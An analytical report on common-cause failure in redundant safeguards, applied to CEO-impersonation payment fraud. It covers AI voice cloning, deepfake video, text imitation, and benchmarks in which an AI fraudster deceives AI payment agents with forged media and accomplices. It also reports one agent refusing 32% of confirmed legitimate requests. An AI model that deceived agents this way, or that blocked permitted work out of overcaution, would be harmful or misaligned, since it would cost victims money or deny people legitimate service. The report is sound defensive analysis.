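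Some equipment is much worse. The highest figure in the 2020 update is for travelling screens, the moving meshes that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. Storm debris or a mass of seaweed reaches both screens in a pair at once, however well each is built. When extreme conditions outside clog the screens, about 15% of failure events in a pair disable both. By the same conversion, a second screen reduces the risk from clogging by a factor of less than four.

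The cause of a failure also affects how often ordinary pumps fail together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1.1% of all failure-to-start events in a pair of motor-driven pumps disable both. The share is 3.5% for events with an environmental cause, 1.9% for human error, and 1.5% for design or installation errors.

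These values are all somewhat uncertain. Data from 1991 to 2005 gave 4.1% for a general pair of components, while a later calculation with data from 1995 to 2005 gave 1.8%. The years mostly overlap, and the details of the earlier calculation were never published. The events are also becoming rarer. Analysts recorded 164 in the five years from 1997 and 13 in the four years from 2017. Ma and colleagues expect this decline to make future estimates harder.

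The fourth condition matters most when applying the 2% figure elsewhere. If two pumps stop because their shared power supply fails, the event doesn't count, because the fault lies outside the pumps. Risk analysts model such dependencies separately, so the 2% is what remains after engineers have listed the shared equipment they know about. A company that applied the figure to an email and a phone call, both received on the chief executive's phone, would leave out the phone, its largest common cause of failure.

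### Satellites, radar and a shared computer

Building channels on different physics is one way to avoid shared weaknesses. The United States does this for missile warning. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later by bouncing radio waves off it. An event that fools one kind of sensor will rarely fool the other. In October 1960, before the satellites existed, a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon, which an infrared sensor can distinguish from a rocket engine.

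The best-known false alarms of the following decades originated outside the sensors. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, and screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other US command centres showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters took off before officers established that neither the satellites nor the radars had detected anything.

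On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then more. Bomber crews started their engines. The same thing happened three days later. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated and reported that a computer chip had failed in the equipment that sent NORAD's warnings to the other command centres. To check that the lines were working, this equipment constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

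The satellites and the radars were as independent as engineers could make them, but their reports passed through the same computers and communications equipment before reaching the people who had to decide. A fault in that equipment could display a false attack even if every sensor reading was correct. An employee who reads the email and the result of the phone check in one payment program depends on that program in the same way.

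Officers caught the errors because they could contact the sensor sites directly and ask what the instruments showed. In 1980, the screens at different command centres also disagreed, which helped. Both checks worked because they bypassed the faulty equipment. Neither would have worked if officers could have queried the radars only through the computer that displayed the attack.

### What redundancy buys without independence

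The software experiments allow a direct comparison of the actual results of voting with those expected if the programs had failed independently. The last column is calculated from the failure rates of the individual programs, and for the NASA experiment it is an upper limit.

| Experiment | Failures per million, one program | Majority of three, measured | Majority of three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
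| 1986, 27 programs | 700 | 40 | 1 |
| NASA follow-up, 20 programs | 6,000 | 200 | 110 at most |
| 2026, 48 AI-written programs | 387 | 131 | 0.3 |

Voting reduced failures about eighteenfold in 1986, thirtyfold in the NASA experiment and threefold in 2026. But the product rule would have predicted reductions of more than 600-fold in 1986 and more than 1,000-fold in 2026.

Voting removes failures that only one program has, but leaves those that two or three share. The gain depends on what proportion of failures are shared, and ordinary testing may increase that proportion. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One explanation they suggest is that testing catches one programmer's slip more easily than a misunderstanding that many people have, perhaps including the person who writes the tests. A later study by Leveson and a colleague found that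 even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that cause coincident failures.

CSR's *Diversity*, an overview by the Centre for Software Reliability in London, favours using different channels together. It notes that Airbus flight-control computers and several railway systems ran for many years with no reported safety failures from software design faults. But a regulator has to judge a system before those years have passed and can't rely on the product rule. The direct way to measure how often the channels fail together is to test the complete system. Showing with 95% confidence that they do so no more than once in a million demands would take about three million demands without a failure.

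A payments department can record the fraud attempts that get past the email check and count how many the phone call then stops. It will never see three million frauds, but it would learn more about the value of the call from even a few dozen such cases than from separate tests of the email filter and the phone procedure.

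## What changes when an adversary chooses where to strike?

Records of fraud stopped by a phone call cover only the frauds that thieves happened to try. If thieves learn which requests get past both the email check and the call, they will send more of those, and the old records will understate the risk. Engineers, by contrast, can apply last year's failure rate to this year's pumps because nobody is timing the faults for when both pumps are weak.

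Eckhardt and Lee's model averages the joint failure probability over cases that arrive by chance. An adversary who knows the channels well sends the single case x on which they are most likely to fail together. With θ again standing for a channel's probability of failing on a given case, the average becomes a maximum:

P(both fail) = the largest value of θ_A(x) × θ_B(x)

The difference can be large. In the earlier example, 10% of requests are hard for each channel, and each channel fails on 9.1% of its hard requests and 0.1% of its easy ones.

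| Share of A's hard requests that are also hard for B | Both fail, requests arrive by chance | Both fail, adversary picks the request |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00083 | 0.0083 |
| Half | 0.00042 | 0.0083 |
| One in ten | 0.00010 | 0.0083 |
| None | 0.00002 | 0.00009 |

Reducing the overlap does not help against this adversary unless the overlap is eliminated completely. The third row is the most misleading for a company that has measured its channels, because they fail together exactly as often as the product rule predicts and so look independent, but the adversary succeeds 83 times as often as that.

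Real attackers don't know θ and have to search for weak cases, which may take a long time, but once they find one they can reuse it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, eight programs failed together on two of a million inputs. Random use would produce one of those inputs about once in 500,000 cases, but an attacker who knew one of them could submit it repeatedly, and the same eight programs would fail every time.

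*How Practical are Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems?* (Obelheiro, Bessani and colleagues, 2006) makes the same distinction between accidents and attacks for services that run on several servers. The paper finds it reasonable to assume that accidents will strike good-quality servers independently, but it doesn't extend that assumption to a coordinated attack, because an attack that works on one of several identical servers works on all of them.

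### Does probability still apply?

*Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that probability is useful even against people who act on purpose, which some security specialists deny. It compares their objection to one engineers once made about software, that failures aren't random because a bug causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. The time of the next failure is still uncertain, because nobody knows which bugs a program contains or when the conditions that trigger them will next arise.

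They argue that "deliberate" likewise describes how a failure comes about but not when it will happen. The attacker has incomplete knowledge of the system, and the system's owner has incomplete knowledge of the attacker. Many attacks happen only once, so the probabilities have to express strength of belief rather than a frequency measured over repeated attacks.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that the estimates will often be poor, because there is plenty of data on vandalism by large crowds but almost none on a single attack by a hostile government. They also accept that the odds change once intruders find a hole, since they may exploit it intensively until the owner closes it. They therefore treat the time until the first successful intrusion separately from what follows. A payments department with no losses in five years has some evidence about how long a first theft might take, but very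 little about what would happen in the week after a thief finds a method that works.

Their argument supports reasoning with probabilities, but it doesn't establish any particular number. It is most useful for comparing designs, because one design may be better than another over a wide range of guesses about the attacker.

They are stricter about independence, and consider claims that channels fail independently hard to justify and rarely, if ever, correct.

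One design they criticise treats two encryption methods as independent if breaking one gives no information that helps to break the other. The employee's phone call relies on a similar assumption, which ignores other reasons why two safeguards might both fail. For example, forging the chief executive's emails may teach a thief nothing about the chief executive's voice, but a long interview on the company's website could supply material for imitating both.

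Whether extra copies help therefore depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which direct computers to the right part of the address system. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, breaking into all 13 takes 13 times the work of breaking into one. If all of them contain the same hidden flaw, an attacker who has used it to break into one can break into the other 12 with almost no extra work. And if one corrupted server can mislead the rest, every additional server gives the attacker another way in.

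Their preferred remedy is *tailored diversity*, in which each layer is strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others. To build it, a designer has to know how each layer performs against each type of attack. If the two channels fail independently within each type, then:

P(both fail) = Σ P(type i) × Q_A(i) × Q_B(i)

Q_A(i) and Q_B(i) are the probabilities that channels A and B, respectively, miss an attack of type i. The company can estimate these probabilities by testing its channels, but the attackers decide how common each type is. The company should therefore look at the type with the largest product Q_A(i) × Q_B(i), even if that type has been rare so far.

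### How much work does a second channel add?

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, calculated the extra effort a saboteur would need against one machine. Three encrypted wires carry an electric motor's position to its controller, which acts on a reading if at least two wires agree. To forge a reading, the saboteur needs the encryption keys for two of the wires. Modern keys are too long to guess, so the paper assumes that some flaw has narrowed the possibilities to T keys, which the saboteur tries one at a time.

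If the wires share a key, t guesses succeed with probability τ = t/T. If each wire has its own key, the best strategy is to work on one wire until its key turns up and spend the remaining guesses on a second. The first key turns up at guess r with probability 1/T, and the t − r guesses that remain find the second with probability (t − r)/T. Adding this up over every possible r gives:

P(two keys found) = t(t − 1) / 2T² ≈ τ²/2

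Dividing the guesses equally among the wires gives only about τ²/3. Each wrong guess rules out a possibility for that wire alone, so the saboteur does better to keep guessing on the wire already guessed most often.

Separate keys help most when the saboteur is seeking only a small chance of success. For a 2% chance, separate keys require ten times as many guesses as a shared key. For a 20% chance they require just over three times as many, and for certainty only twice as many. A second channel therefore protects well against a saboteur who can barely attack the first, but only weakly against one who can defeat each channel outright.

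Gashi and colleagues also consider flaws that enter through a supplier. Suppose 10% of the encryption products on a large market contain a serious flaw known to the attacker, and the designer can't tell which. With one product on all three wires, the attacker can forge readings with probability 0.1. Adding a second product doesn't help, because one of the two must serve two wires, and the attack succeeds exactly when that product is flawed. Using three different products reduces the probability to about 0.028.

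The three products also make spying easier. An eavesdropper needs only one flawed wire, and the chance that at least one is flawed rises from 0.1 to 0.27. If more than half of the products on the market were flawed, using three of them would make forgery more likely too.

The keys in this model are unrelated, so finding one doesn't help the adversary find the next. Gashi and colleagues mention the opposite case, in which the first success makes the second easier, but leave it for later work. That case matters a lot when the adversary imitates people.

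### One model of the target, many channels

In a simple model, let F be the effort needed to learn to defeat one channel from scratch. If each of n channels requires a separate skill, as forging a signature and mimicking a voice once did, the attacker's total effort is nF.

Now suppose the attacker spends F once on a model that reproduces how the chief executive writes, talks and makes decisions. Adapting the model to each channel costs a smaller amount, m, so the total for n channels is F + nm. With the invented values F = 10 and m = 1, the costs are as follows.

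| Channels | Separate skills (nF) | One reusable model (F + nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 50 | 15 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 |

Defeating five channels costs the attacker 15 instead of 50. If a successful fraud is worth 30, the company can remove the profit with three channels at the higher cost but needs twenty at the lower cost.

The conclusion depends on m being small, and for some channels it won't be. A model of how somebody talks can't produce a key stored inside that person's security device. If defeating one of the five channels costs 10, the total rises from 15 to 24, and that channel adds as much cost as ten channels that the attacker can imitate. Skill may also transfer badly from one channel to another. Software that writes perfect emails might produce a voice that falters when the employee asks an unexpected question, and m would then be close to F.

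The model also leaves out the risk of getting caught. Each additional channel gives somebody another chance to become suspicious. If each channel exposes the attacker 20% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of attacks get through five channels undetected, however cheap the imitation is. But the model overstates the strength of the defence if part of F pays for software that works on many targets, because the cost per target falls as the attacker reuses it.

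### Thousands of attempts

Small failure probabilities also matter when an adversary can easily make many attempts. At the joint failure probability of 0.00108 from the beta-factor example, 3,000 attempts would produce about three successful frauds on average, compared with 0.3 if the channels failed independently.

If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 96% when the channels share a tenth of their failures and 26% when they share none. At an invented cost of $5 per attempt, a success costs the thief about $4,600 on average in the first case and $50,000 in the second, so a theft worth $20,000 is profitable only in the first.

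A thief can spread these attempts over 3,000 companies, so that each sees only one suspicious email and has no reason to think its checks are under strain. The figure of 0.00108 also holds only if the thief learns nothing from earlier attempts. A thief who notes which requests came closest to working will do better in the second thousand attempts than in the first.

### A defence built for this problem

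Certificate authorities have had to plan for an adversary who chooses where to strike. They issue the digital certificates that let a browser recognise a genuine website. Before issuing one, an authority checks that the applicant controls the site's domain, for example by asking them to publish a code on the site and then fetching the page. This check has to use an unprotected connection, because the certificate that would protect it doesn't exist yet.

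The weakness is in internet routing. Network operators use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach, and the protocol itself doesn't verify these announcements. An attacker who runs a network can announce a victim's addresses, and part of the internet will then send the victim's traffic to the attacker. If the authority is in that part, it fetches the code from the attacker's server and issues a valid certificate to the attacker.

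*Bamboozling certificate authorities with BGP* (Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2018) analysed these attacks four years before thieves used one against customers of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. The thieves redirected traffic for a software file that the exchange's pages loaded from another company, and replaced the file with their own. They took about $1.9 million from 325 wallets in two hours, according to The Record's *KLAYswap crypto users lose funds after BGP hijack*.

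The defence is to fetch the page from several places. False announcements often reach only part of the internet, so a distant location may still connect to the real site and find no code there. To deceive every location, the attacker has to spread the announcement widely, which makes monitoring services more likely to notice it.

Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, introduced the method in February 2020, adding three remote locations in Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt, all in Amazon's data centres. Let's Encrypt's own data centre and at least two of the three remote locations had to find the code. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues tested the system by hijacking traffic to their own domains in 62 arrangements, and reported the results in *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let’s Encrypt*. A single location would have stopped 48% of the attacks, and the new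 system stopped 67%. Requiring all the locations to agree would have stopped 94%.

They also simulated attacks on real domains from 1,000 randomly chosen networks. For the median domain, the share of networks unable to obtain a false certificate rose from 62% to 94%. An extra location in Paris would have raised it to 97.5%, and another in Singapore only to 97.7%. The new checks caused a modest number of false alarms, temporarily rejecting about 1% of certificates each day, often because a change to a site's address records hadn't yet spread everywhere.

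Those simulations covered attacks on the route to the website. *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* (Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues, 2023) also simulated attacks on the routes to name servers. Each location gets the site's address from name servers before fetching a page, so an attacker who hijacks the route to one can supply a false address. The simulated attacker could pick the weakest of these targets and try several times.

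This freedom alone cut the median domain's protection from 94.6% to 75.6%. The share of networks that could attack successfully rose from 5.4% to 24.4%, although the number of checking locations hadn't changed. Operators have only partly adopted signed records of who may announce which addresses, but these records still raised protection to 88.6%. The study's abstract gives 76% protection for a single location, though its detailed results suggest a lower figure. By the abstract's figures, adding locations roughly halved the share of networks that could succeed.

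Cimaszewski and colleagues then compared ways to improve the system.

| Remote locations | Disagreements allowed | Networks unable to attack the median domain |
|---|---|---|
| 3, one cloud company | 1 | 88.6% |
| 5, one cloud company | 1 | 94.6% |
| 8, one cloud company | 1 | 97.0% |
| 5, more than one cloud company | 1 | 97.5% |
| 3, one cloud company | 0 | 96.5% |
| 5, more than one cloud company | 0 | 99.3% |

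Adding two locations with a different company helped more than adding five with the same company. Data centres that belong to one company tend to connect to the same neighbouring networks, so a false announcement that reaches one is more likely to reach the others. Two Amazon data centres share 34% of their neighbouring networks on average, while an Amazon and a Google data centre share 10%.

Requiring full agreement helped because Frankfurt was the only remote location outside the United States. If the system tolerated one disagreement, an attack detected only from Frankfurt would still succeed.

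### The rules since 2025

Let's Encrypt could not solve the problem alone, because any certificate authority can issue a certificate for a domain unless the domain's owner has restricted which ones may. Most owners had set no such restriction when *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks* (2020) appeared, so an attacker could look for the weakest of several hundred authorities. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024), which certificate authorities and browser makers approved with no votes against, made the method compulsory for website certificates. A later ballot extended it to email certificates.

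The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* introduce the rule in stages. From March 2025, authorities had to check from at least two remote locations but could ignore the result. Since 15 September 2025, they must refuse the certificate if too many locations disagree. The minimum rose to three locations in March 2026 and four in June, and will rise to five on 15 December 2026. Locations must be at least 500 km apart, and since March 2026 those that confirm the result must be in the regions of at least two regional internet registries.

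Some of the rules deal with shared dependencies. One location may not reuse address records that another looked up, since an attacker who corrupted those records once would then deceive both. An authority may retry a failed check as often as it likes, but it can't carry over confirmations from an earlier attempt. Otherwise, an attacker could deceive the locations one at a time.

The rules on disagreement are looser. An authority that uses two to five remote locations may ignore one that disagrees, and an authority that uses six or more may ignore two. Four confirmations are enough with five or six locations. A sixth location gives an attacker another way to reach four, so it can reduce false refusals but can't make this attack harder.

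Placing the locations far apart also doesn't make them fully independent. The rules don't require them to use different cloud companies, although Cimaszewski and colleagues found that doing so made a large difference. All the locations still depend on the domain's own name servers and website, so an intruder who controls either can give every location the same false answer.

Some routing attacks also reach every location at once. Routers follow the announcement that covers the smallest block of addresses, so an attacker who announces a smaller block than the victim's can draw traffic from almost the whole internet. Cimaszewski and colleagues left these attacks out of their simulations, partly because 89.5% of the address blocks they studied either were already too small for such an attack or had a signed record that can help block it. Other attacks begin by deceiving people. LACNIC, the internet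 address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, describes a July 2025 hijack in which attackers combined a technical attack with social engineering and exploited weaknesses in how a network provider accepts new customers.

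## Can AI imitate one person in voice, video and text?

An attacker can use a single model of the chief executive to attack several channels with little effort only if AI can already convincingly imitate the executive's voice, face and emails. Researchers have mainly tested these imitations one at a time, and most of their participants had no money at stake.

### Cloned voices

An employee on the phone may ask whether the voice belongs to the chief executive and, if they have heard of voice cloning, whether a person is speaking at all. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested how well people answer these questions, using two separate groups of about 300 listeners.

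They used a commercial service from ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 speakers, each from two recordings. In the first test, listeners heard two clips, usually a few seconds long and with different words, and said whether the same person spoke in both. Nobody told the listeners that some of the voices were artificial.

| What listeners heard | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
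| Two real clips of one speaker | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Real clips of two speakers with similar voices | 11% |

A clone was far more convincing than a real person with a similar voice. But only 27% of listeners accepted every clone they heard, compared with 59% who accepted every genuine pair.

In the second test, listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so an employee might find it somewhat easier to recognize a clone in a conversation.

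That level of accuracy is of little use to a payments department. If one caller in a hundred were a clone, an employee with these error rates would suspect about a third of all callers, and fewer than 2% of those suspected would be clones.

Other experiments have found similar or slightly higher accuracy. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that listeners were 60% to 80% accurate in many of them, and that the choice of cloning software alone can change the average by up to 20%.

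Brief training has so far done little to help listeners tell cloned speech from human speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 Mandarin speakers judge 297 sentences, listen for about 12 minutes to recordings labelled "human" or "AI", and then judge 297 more. The listeners' answers barely improved, although after the training scalp electrodes picked up different brain responses to human and cloned speech within half a second of the sound.

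Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the ear registers differences people haven't yet learned to use, and that better training might teach them to. They may be right, since 12 minutes is very little practice. But *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) also concludes that short training helps only modestly, and clones are likely to improve while longer training is being developed.

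### Does it help to know the speaker?

The listeners in these two experiments had not known the speakers for long, whereas an accounts employee may have heard the chief executive's voice every week for years.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also used unfamiliar voices and warn that people who know a speaker well may be harder to fool. Their 50 listeners compared 40 real voices with clones made from about four minutes of speech each. The clones could sound as real as the human voices but not more real, whereas earlier experiments had found that AI-generated pictures of faces could seem more real than pictures of actual people. Listeners also rated the clones as more dominant than the human voices, which would help a thief impersonate someone's boss.

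The test favoured the clones in one respect. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from both the human and the artificial recordings, so listeners lost cues they might have had on a real call.

Some evidence suggests that knowing a person's voice gives little protection against a clone of it. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* cites an experiment in which participants heard the cloned voice of a university professor they knew and recognised the clone in only 37% of cases. The experiment used one voice and one cloning method, so it isn't conclusive, but a company would be taking a risk if it assumed that its staff would notice a clone.

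### Faces on video

Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, varied how well viewers knew the people on screen. They showed each of 24 viewers 104 silent clips, about 13 seconds long, half of which were genuine. Some clips showed celebrities, and others showed actors whom the viewers knew only from a short introductory video. After each clip, viewers said whether it showed a particular named person, such as Barack Obama. The researchers did not mention deepfakes until afterwards.

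| Whose face the clip seemed to show | Fakes accepted | Genuine clips rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar celebrity | 31.9% | 9.6% |
| Actor introduced shortly before | 20.4% | 28.2% |
| Celebrity, with a human lookalike as the "fake" | 7.7% | 1.8% |

Viewers accepted the most fakes when they knew the face, but they also accepted many more of the genuine clips. The gap between genuine clips accepted and fakes accepted was 58 percentage points for familiar faces and 51 for the others, so familiarity slightly improved their ability to tell the two apart. Its main effect was to make them more willing to accept clips as genuine, which is also how Arisoy and colleagues explain the result.

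Viewers' readiness to accept a call as genuine is still a problem when they are approving a payment, because accepting one fake can do far more harm than questioning one genuine call.

The percentages are less reliable than this pattern. The study used only three unfamiliar actors, and the familiar faces were celebrities rather than colleagues. Part of the material came from a collection published in 2020, and today's fakes are better. Viewers caught only 46% of the fakes among the clips the researchers gathered themselves from YouTube.

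Sound should help viewers spot fake videos because it gives them a second thing to check. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed each of 195 young adults four short videos of public figures speaking. The participants judged 79% of the genuine videos and 72% of the fakes correctly, and were equally confident about both.

Chen and Goh also asked which cues people had used. For about 80% of the fakes, participants said they had relied on what they saw, what they heard and what they already knew about the person. Participants who combined all three kinds of cue were no better at catching fakes than those who used fewer, but combining cues did seem to help them recognise genuine videos.

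This evidence is limited because participants chose their own cues and very few relied on only one kind. But it is consistent with a shared dependency. A viewer may treat the picture and the voice as two checks, although both arrive in one file from one sender, who can prepare them together.

### Gestures on a live call

*Face-swap* software can replace the face of the person at the camera in each frame of a live video call. It may make visible errors when that person turns away or puts a hand in front of their face, so the employee can ask the caller to do either.

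*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) describes 108 live sessions recorded with six volunteers. The volunteers appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used one of two free tools, DeepFaceLive or FaceFusion, to replace their face with someone else's in the other 72. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds and then received a random series of instructions, typically six.

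A detection program scored the videos. Its *AUC* is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen fake a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine video, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.878 for the seconds of sitting still and 0.988 averaged over all the gestures in a session.

Some of that improvement may come from averaging more video, since the program compared one short segment with half a dozen. The results for each kind of gesture alone are weaker.

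| Action | AUC against DeepFaceLive | AUC against FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Turning or leaning the head scored high against both tools. Combined actions, such as covering the mouth while turning left, did well only against DeepFaceLive. Smiling or raising the eyebrows made little difference. The test had only six volunteers, so none of these improvements is large enough to rule out chance.

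In the clearest result for a single kind of gesture, the program was worse at detecting FaceFusion when volunteers covered part of their face than when they sat still. This may be because FaceFusion was running with an option that keeps a hand visible in front of the swapped face, but Firc and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the option off, so they can't be sure. Even so, people who ask callers to wave a hand in front of their face shouldn't rely on that alone.

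For each volunteer, gestures also took longer to register in the fake sessions than in the genuine ones, typically by about a second. The delay was most revealing when volunteers covered their faces, which was a poor test for FaceFusion when judged by the picture alone. An employee would find the delay hard to use as a warning sign, since an ordinary video call can also lag by a second.

The complete system, which combined several detectors with the gestures, let through two of the 72 fakes and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. Those are good results for a bank that can install such software, but they don't show how well an employee would tell fakes from genuine sessions by watching the screen.

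### Written messages

To imitate someone in text, an imitator must reproduce how the person writes and what they know, but not their voice or face. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could detect such imitations of someone they knew. Each of the 114 participants had several three-minute chats with either an acquaintance or an AI model posing as that acquaintance, and then said which it was.

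The researchers imitated 12 people in two ways. In the simpler one, they gave a commercial model a sample of the person's chats. In the other, they *fine-tuned* (further trained) a small open model on the person's old messages. They also gave most of the models a searchable memory of the person's life, drawn from the same messages.

| Who was chatting | Judged to be the real person |
|---|---|
| The real person | 71% |
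| Small model, fine-tuned on the full message history, with memory | 44% |
| Small model, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a sample chat and memory | 25% |
| GPT-4o, with a sample chat and memory | 5% |

The best imitation fooled people in almost half of the chats. The computing for such a model cost less than $5, so the hard part is getting the person's messages, which a thief who controls their mailbox already has.

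Participants also mistook the real person for an AI 29% of the time. They knew that some of their partners were AIs and were looking for signs of it. An employee answering email without that suspicion would probably trust more messages, both genuine and fake.

Close friends and siblings who rarely texted the person were also fooled. This matters for companies, where a junior employee may know the chief executive by sight but rarely exchange messages with them.

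Questions about current events or about where the person was at that moment reliably exposed the AI. The models dated from 2024 and could not look anything up, but a current model with web access can report last night's football score, so questions about current events are now less reliable. A question about the person's surroundings may still work, but only if the employee can check the answer.

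In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), children at a summer camp chatted anonymously with one another and with AI models that imitated each of them, then voted on who was artificial. They voted correctly 79% of the time on the first day and 87% on the second, even though by then the models had more personal information and their messages resembled the children's more closely.

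That result is less impressive than it sounds. In a game with three students and three imitators, three of a student's five fellow players are artificial, so a random first vote is right 60% of the time. The improvement between the two days was small enough to be due to chance, and the imitators ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

The change in tactics was clearer, with the share of messages that exploited something the AI couldn't know rising from 3% to 15%. One message asked what colour the wall was, which all the students could see. An employee and a chief executive in different cities have less in common to ask about.

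When software rather than people judges the imitation, AI does worse. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six recent models to write in the style of 100 Amazon product reviewers whose style was especially consistent.

The program represents each text's style as a list of numbers and measures the distance between lists. Reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it came within 0.26 of the real author's text. Most models had trouble getting that close. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves.

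*Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) likewise found that models given only a few examples of a person's writing often fall back on a generic tone. More determined attacks can do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite work by Alperin and colleagues (2025) in which open models got past authorship-verification software in up to 78% of attempts.

These tests are probably too strict as a guide to payment fraud. An accounts department rarely runs such software on its email, and a two-line request would give the software little to measure. Gupta and Ishihara are right to distinguish copying from real imitation of style, but the difference would not matter to a thief. Copying the chief executive's own phrases may even make an email more convincing.

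### When the target is an AI agent

A company may also have an AI agent check invoices, so the attacker has to fool software. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as personal assistants that could use simulated payment, shopping and messaging apps. Another AI model played the fraudster and backed up its story with forged images, documents, websites, apps and videos. The 608 tasks were based on real fraud cases.

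The fraudster got money or sensitive information in 7.1% of tasks against Claude Opus 5, the most resistant model, and in 34.5% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the least resistant.

The agents used a tool to check between 46% and 82% of the claims they could have checked, depending on the model and on whether the tasks were in Chinese or English. They failed to point out between 22% and 71% of the false media. This second measure is harsh because an agent that refused a payment out of general caution still counted as having missed the fake.

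Checking claims more often did not always prevent fraud. Qwen 3.8 Flash checked about 80% of claims and missed fewer fakes than any other model, yet the fraudster succeeded in 29% of its Chinese tasks.

He and colleagues ran 86 scenarios with and without forged media. The attacks' average success rate rose from 19.9% with text alone to 29.2% with media, even though the agents checked 65% of claims when they saw media, compared with 55% when they didn't.

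In one case, a fraudster offered GPT-5.6 Sol a family holiday and supplied a screenshot, a brochure, a booking app and a website. The details matched across all four, so the agent treated them as support for one another and paid. But all four came from the fraudster, so their agreement was not independent evidence that the offer was real.

At the third of the benchmark's four difficulty levels, the agent has little or no access to independent confirmation. At the fourth, accomplices falsely confirm the fraudster's story. The success rate over all tasks at each level rose from 19.9% at the third to 27.4% at the fourth, with an increase for every model. The scripts can also differ between levels, so the accomplices may not account for the whole increase.

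Agents checked claims less often in *SEA*, an earlier text-only benchmark (He, Han and colleagues, 2026). Each of the 11 models tested checked fewer than 32% of the claims it could have checked. Attacks succeeded much more often once the agent could no longer reach anyone independent. When accomplices answered instead, some agents called a family member to check, heard the story confirmed and went ahead with more confidence than before. The two benchmarks used different models and tasks, so the higher rates of checking in the later one don't prove that agents have become more careful.

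Instructions can make an agent more cautious without making it better at spotting fakes. When *Multimodal-SEA* gave GPT-5.6 Sol explicit safety rules, the fraudster's success rate on the Chinese tasks fell from 34.8% to 10.8%, but the share of fakes the model missed rose from 50% to 64%. Caution can also block legitimate requests, and Claude Opus 5 refused 32% of them even after a check had confirmed them.

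### The missing joint measurement

When an employee receives an email and then a call, the important figure is the chance that the call fools someone the email has already fooled. No published experiment appears to measure this for AI imitations of one person. The studies above differ in their participants, targets and software.

A few studies come close to testing whether AI can imitate one person in voice, video and text. Participants in Chen and Goh's study judged pictures and sound together, but in a single clip. He et al. combined text with several kinds of media, but their targets were AI agents and the media all supported one conversation. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) describes a laboratory study with both phishing emails and scam calls. All the calls used the same synthetic voice, so the study did not test whether people would accept a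 clone of somebody they knew.

Without a joint measurement, the separate results allow only wide limits. If an email fools people with probability p and a call with probability q, then:

p + q − 1 ≤ P(both fool the same person) ≤ the smaller of p and q

The lower limit is zero if p + q − 1 is negative. Here p is 44%, the share of chats in which Shi and colleagues' best model passed as the real person. The value of q depends on the listener. Alert listeners took 39% of Barrington and colleagues' clones for real voices, while listeners who weren't thinking about clones accepted about 80% of them as the same speaker. For video, the figure is 32%, the share of familiar faces that Arisoy and colleagues' viewers wrongly accepted.

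| Forms that must all succeed | If they fail independently | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Text and voice, alert listener | 17% | 0% to 39% |
| Text and voice, unsuspecting listener | 36% | 24% to 44% |
| Text, voice and video, alert listener | 6% | 0% to 32% |

The experiments differ too much for these figures to be forecasts, but the figures do show how much is unknown. With all three forms, the true figure could be more than five times what the product rule gives. The second row shows that if clones are this convincing to people who suspect nothing, the call reduces the risk only from 44% to 36%, even when it is completely independent of the email.

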